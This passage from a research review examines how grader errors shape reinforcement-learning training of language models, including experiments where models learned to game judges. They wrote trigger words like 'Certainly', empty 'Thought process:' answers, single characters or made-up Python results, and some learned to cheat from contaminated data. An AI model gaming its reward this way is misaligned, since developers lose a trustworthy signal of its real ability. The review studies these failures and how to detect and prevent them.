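If the grader gives a score, a developer can raise the threshold for acceptance. This lowers α and raises β, and the limit rises if the ratio of α to 1 − β falls. Suppose a stricter threshold accepts half of the right answers and 0.5% of the wrong ones. With p = 0.1, the limit rises from 68% to 92%, but the average number of attempts per accepted answer also rises, from 7 to 18.

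The best achievable accuracy depends on how the grader behaves at very strict thresholds. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result of this kind from *ROC-n-reroll* (2026). It uses the grader's ROC curve, which plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the threshold varies. The accuracy limit depends on the part of the curve where almost no wrong answers are accepted, and measurements with few attempts can't predict that part. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that the loss from an imperfect grader also depends on how well the model's attempts cover the right answers.

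Real problems complicate this because their difficulty varies so much. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. With many more attempts, the model produces a right answer 98% of the time, but its most common answer is right only about 43% of the time, so the difficulty is in recognizing right answers.

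Adding more judges may not help, since a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight judges. A majority vote lowers the limit if it raises the ratio of the false acceptance rate to the acceptance rate for right answers. Iyengar found that votes by real judges raise this ratio on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Because the best choice varies, Iyengar uses a small labeled trial to choose the models, the number of attempts and the amount of judging. Across several such decisions, its choices came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule tested, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

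Developers also build training data by keeping only the answers a grader accepts. The share of wrong answers in the data is one minus the grader's precision, and even a small share can matter. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers trained six models on another model's solutions, 1.2% of which involved cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of later reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed.

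### Random errors weaken the training signal

Most RLVR uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant, which compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. It makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. An attempt's advantage is the difference between its reward and the average, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

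Suppose one of four attempts is right. A perfect grader gives it a reward of 1 and the others 0. The average is 0.25, so the differences from the average are +0.75 for the right attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one. Now suppose the grader randomly accepts a wrong attempt with probability α = 0.1 and rejects a right one with probability β = 0.2. The expected reward is 0.8 for the right attempt and 0.1 for each wrong one, the average is 0.275, and the differences are +0.525 and −0.175. The errors multiply each difference by 1 − α − β = 0.7.

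When a grader's errors are random, training still favors right answers on average, only more slowly, as long as 1 − α − β is positive. Here α is the probability that the grader accepts a wrong attempt, and β is the probability that it rejects a right one. A wrong attempt therefore has an expected reward of α and a right attempt 1 − β, so the errors shrink the gap between them from 1 to 1 − α − β. Subtracting the average reward removes the α that both share but leaves the gap unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the training signal but not its direction.

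*Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that noise of this kind changes the speed of learning but not the final result, and that accuracy falls if the index is negative. Experiments on Python programming matched the predicted direction. The prediction about the final result assumes unlimited training and no penalty for moving away from the starting model (a KL penalty). Many developers use a KL penalty, and training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, so a weaker reward leaves the model closer to where it started.

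The index also doesn't fully predict the results of training. Gupta and Joshi report that in the same experiments, with the index at 0.3, accuracy was 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8% for correct rewards. They also cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed only 30%, although the index was still 0.4.

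### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Many real grader errors depend on the model's output, so the model can learn to cause them. For example, if a judge accepts every answer that contains a certain phrase, the model can learn to write the phrase, and α then rises during training. A model can't learn to cause random errors, because nothing in its output makes them more likely.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this by controlling every grader error while training models on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with an exact grader, added one kind of error at a time, and trained a new model with each version. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems.

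| Grader used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
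| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors lowered Qwen's score by only a few points, even at a 50% error rate. They lowered OLMo's score more, which shows that "slower learning" can mean a lower score when training stops after a fixed number of steps.

The two trigger words had very different effects. With "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word and then solve the problem much as before. Soon nearly every attempt earned a reward, whether it was right or not. Rewards within a group no longer differed, so every advantage was zero and learning stopped. With "python", the model learned to write Python-like code and make up the result, since it couldn't run code. In one example it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. The reward favored this behavior, which replaced correct arithmetic, so training destroyed a skill the model already had.

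To predict which triggers do this, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. It is the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would get from an exact grader. A positive value means that these outputs are right more often than the model's other attempts at the same problem. They then trained models with a variety of three-word triggers, including these four:

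| Trigger | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two triggers have almost the same conditional advantage, but only the common one caused a collapse. The model with that trigger ended up repeating its instructions, which contained the phrase, instead of answering. The rarer trigger disappeared because outputs that contained it were usually wrong and the model learned to do the arithmetic correctly first. In another test, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the trigger "python", so it did no harm.

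Error rates measured before training are a poor guide to how well training will work. In one comparison, a grader accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. A second grader accepted them only on one side, so its rate of accepting wrong answers (α) was lower at the start. Training with the second grader gave worse results, probably because it taught the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

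False rejections did much less harm, even in extreme cases. When a grader rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both models still learned arithmetic, because only correct answers earned a reward. But if a grader rejects every right answer to some kind of question, the model has no useful signal to learn from on those questions.

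These experiments used a single arithmetic task and errors the researchers invented. But the pattern also held for a model with 32 billion parameters and two other training algorithms.

### Training runs that collapsed

Real graders have caused similar failures. In the failed run that led Zhao and colleagues to test empty answers, Qwen2.5-72B was the judge, and the trained model's outputs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94% of the outputs became "Thought process:". The judge accepted this answer for almost any question, so the model could earn reward without writing anything else.

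Huang and colleagues show that a more accurate judge can be worse for training. They trained again with the cascade described earlier, but replaced its judge with R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, a fine-tuned version of the same model that was more accurate on a fixed set of answers. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o regraded attempts at 1,000 training questions.

With the fine-tuned judge, the reward jumped after about 450 steps while GPT-4o's estimate of the true reward fell steeply. The model was submitting a single character, such as an opening brace, or long strings of nonsense. The best checkpoint trained with the fine-tuned judge averaged 55.6% on the six benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for the original judge. That gap understates the harm, because the checkpoint came before the drop in estimated true reward. On another training set, using the fine-tuned judge instead of the original lowered the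 best average from 58.7% to 55.5%.

The original judge also accepted many empty answers in a separate test, but the model never exploited this in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model was too weak to discover it, in which case a stronger model might. When they trained with xVerify, the judge that had resisted nearly all deceptive answers, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's estimate throughout.

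Whether a model finds a loophole can depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that repeated the same training ten times with different random seeds. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. A developer who ran the training only once could have missed the problem.

False acceptances don't always lead to this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models with weak unit tests that accepted some wrong programs, and the share of reward from those programs didn't grow. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. One likely reason is that a bug that passes one task's tests usually doesn't help on another, whereas "Thought process:" works on almost any question. Still, nearly half of the extra reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a few tasks that a check before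 training could have identified.

### "Good enough" or "destructive"

Two papers from 2026 appear to disagree about how much grader error training can tolerate. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP programming tasks and randomly reversed the test results. When each problem had a 20% chance of having all its results reversed, the average test score late in training was within 1 percentage point of the score with correct results. At 30% it was about 2 points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially.

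Plesner and colleagues are more cautious in the paper than in its title, and say that their results don't establish a general threshold. The validation set has only 90 problems, and the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The way the errors were added also helped. Reversing every result in a group flips the sign of each advantage. If this happens with probability 0.2, the average signal is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the original and still points in the right direction. Reversing the results of individual attempts or tests scrambles the comparisons within a group. At a rate of only 10%, this lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.6 points, though most of these estimates rest on one or two runs.

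They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether a program would pass. A judge with 30 billion parameters led to a best score of 0.871, compared with 0.900 for real tests, but one with 4 billion led to only 0.704. The small judge's reward kept rising while the real score fell, as in the hacked run described by Huang and colleagues. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct programs, so high recall did not prevent this fall.

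Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined an earlier finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B learns nearly as well from wrong reference answers as from right ones. At least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. Some questions had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the matcher had missed an equivalent form. The grader's false rejections had therefore made training look more tolerant of errors than it was.

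With the right answers removed, training on wrong references gave accuracy 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct ones. This was no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. None of five modified training algorithms recovered the lost accuracy.

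Ordinary human mistakes had a similar effect. Of 600 sampled tasks that ask for a database query, 62% had errors. Training on the original tasks instead of corrected ones lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five models, the largest with 685 billion parameters.

Youden's index helps explain why wrong references do more harm than random reversals. On a question with a wrong reference, the grader rejects every right answer, so β is 1, and it accepts the wrong answers that match. The index is then negative (−α), so training pushes the model toward the mistake. In the mathematics experiment, α was high because the references were the model's own earlier errors, and the model earned far more reward from them than from correct references. The index doesn't explain why random numbers used as references left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points worse than before training, since they would seldom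 match any answer and so should have had little effect.

Gupta and Joshi cover both papers in their review and conclude that the two are about different kinds of error. Their classification is roughly as follows:

| Kind of error | Example | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Rewards reversed by chance | Slower learning, and sometimes a lower final score |
| Tied to particular questions | Wrong references, weak tests | Anything from little effect to a gradual loss of accuracy |
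| Triggered by something the model can write | A judge that accepts empty answers | A plateau or a collapse |

This resolves most of the disagreement. A title such as "good enough" is fair for random reversals but not for the small judge in the same paper. However, the classification is easier to apply after training than before, because whether an error belongs in the last row depends on whether the model finds the trigger. A stronger model, or the same model trained for longer, may find a trigger that earlier tests missed.

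### Protecting a training run

The remedy also depends on the kind of error. If errors are random and the developer knows α and β, the algorithm can compensate for them. Zhu and Kang tried this on errors caused by wrong references. It didn't help, even though they supplied the true error rate, but correcting the references did.

For triggered errors, occasional use of a better grader can be enough. Egashira and colleagues switched to the exact grader on one step in ten, which mostly repaired the runs that had plateaued. They needed it on every second step to prevent the "python" collapse. The models usually kept using the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning. Fine-tuning the judge on known deceptive answers can also work. In the study of hardened judges that Gupta and Joshi cite, this prevented all eight collapses that the original judge had caused, although new tokens could still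 fool the hardened judges.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring α and β on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted grader's score alongside the reward. Huang and colleagues detected reward hacking this way in a run that would have looked successful from its rising reward alone.

### Evidence mostly from Qwen models

Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters, most tasks were mathematical, and several central results each come from a single run.

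Qwen models respond unusually to bad rewards. In one study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One possible reason is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could complete the wording of 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 3.8%. Other researchers attribute the gains to details of the training algorithm or to the strength of the model, and the question is still open.

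Results from Qwen on older benchmarks may therefore make training look more tolerant of grader errors than it would be for other models. But Qwen results may also make cheating look more harmful than it would be for other models, since both models that collapsed after learning from cheating solutions were Qwen models, while Llama-3.1-8B cheated little or not at all. The review found no training studies of graders for agents that carry out long tasks, although audits have shown such graders accept many wrong results.
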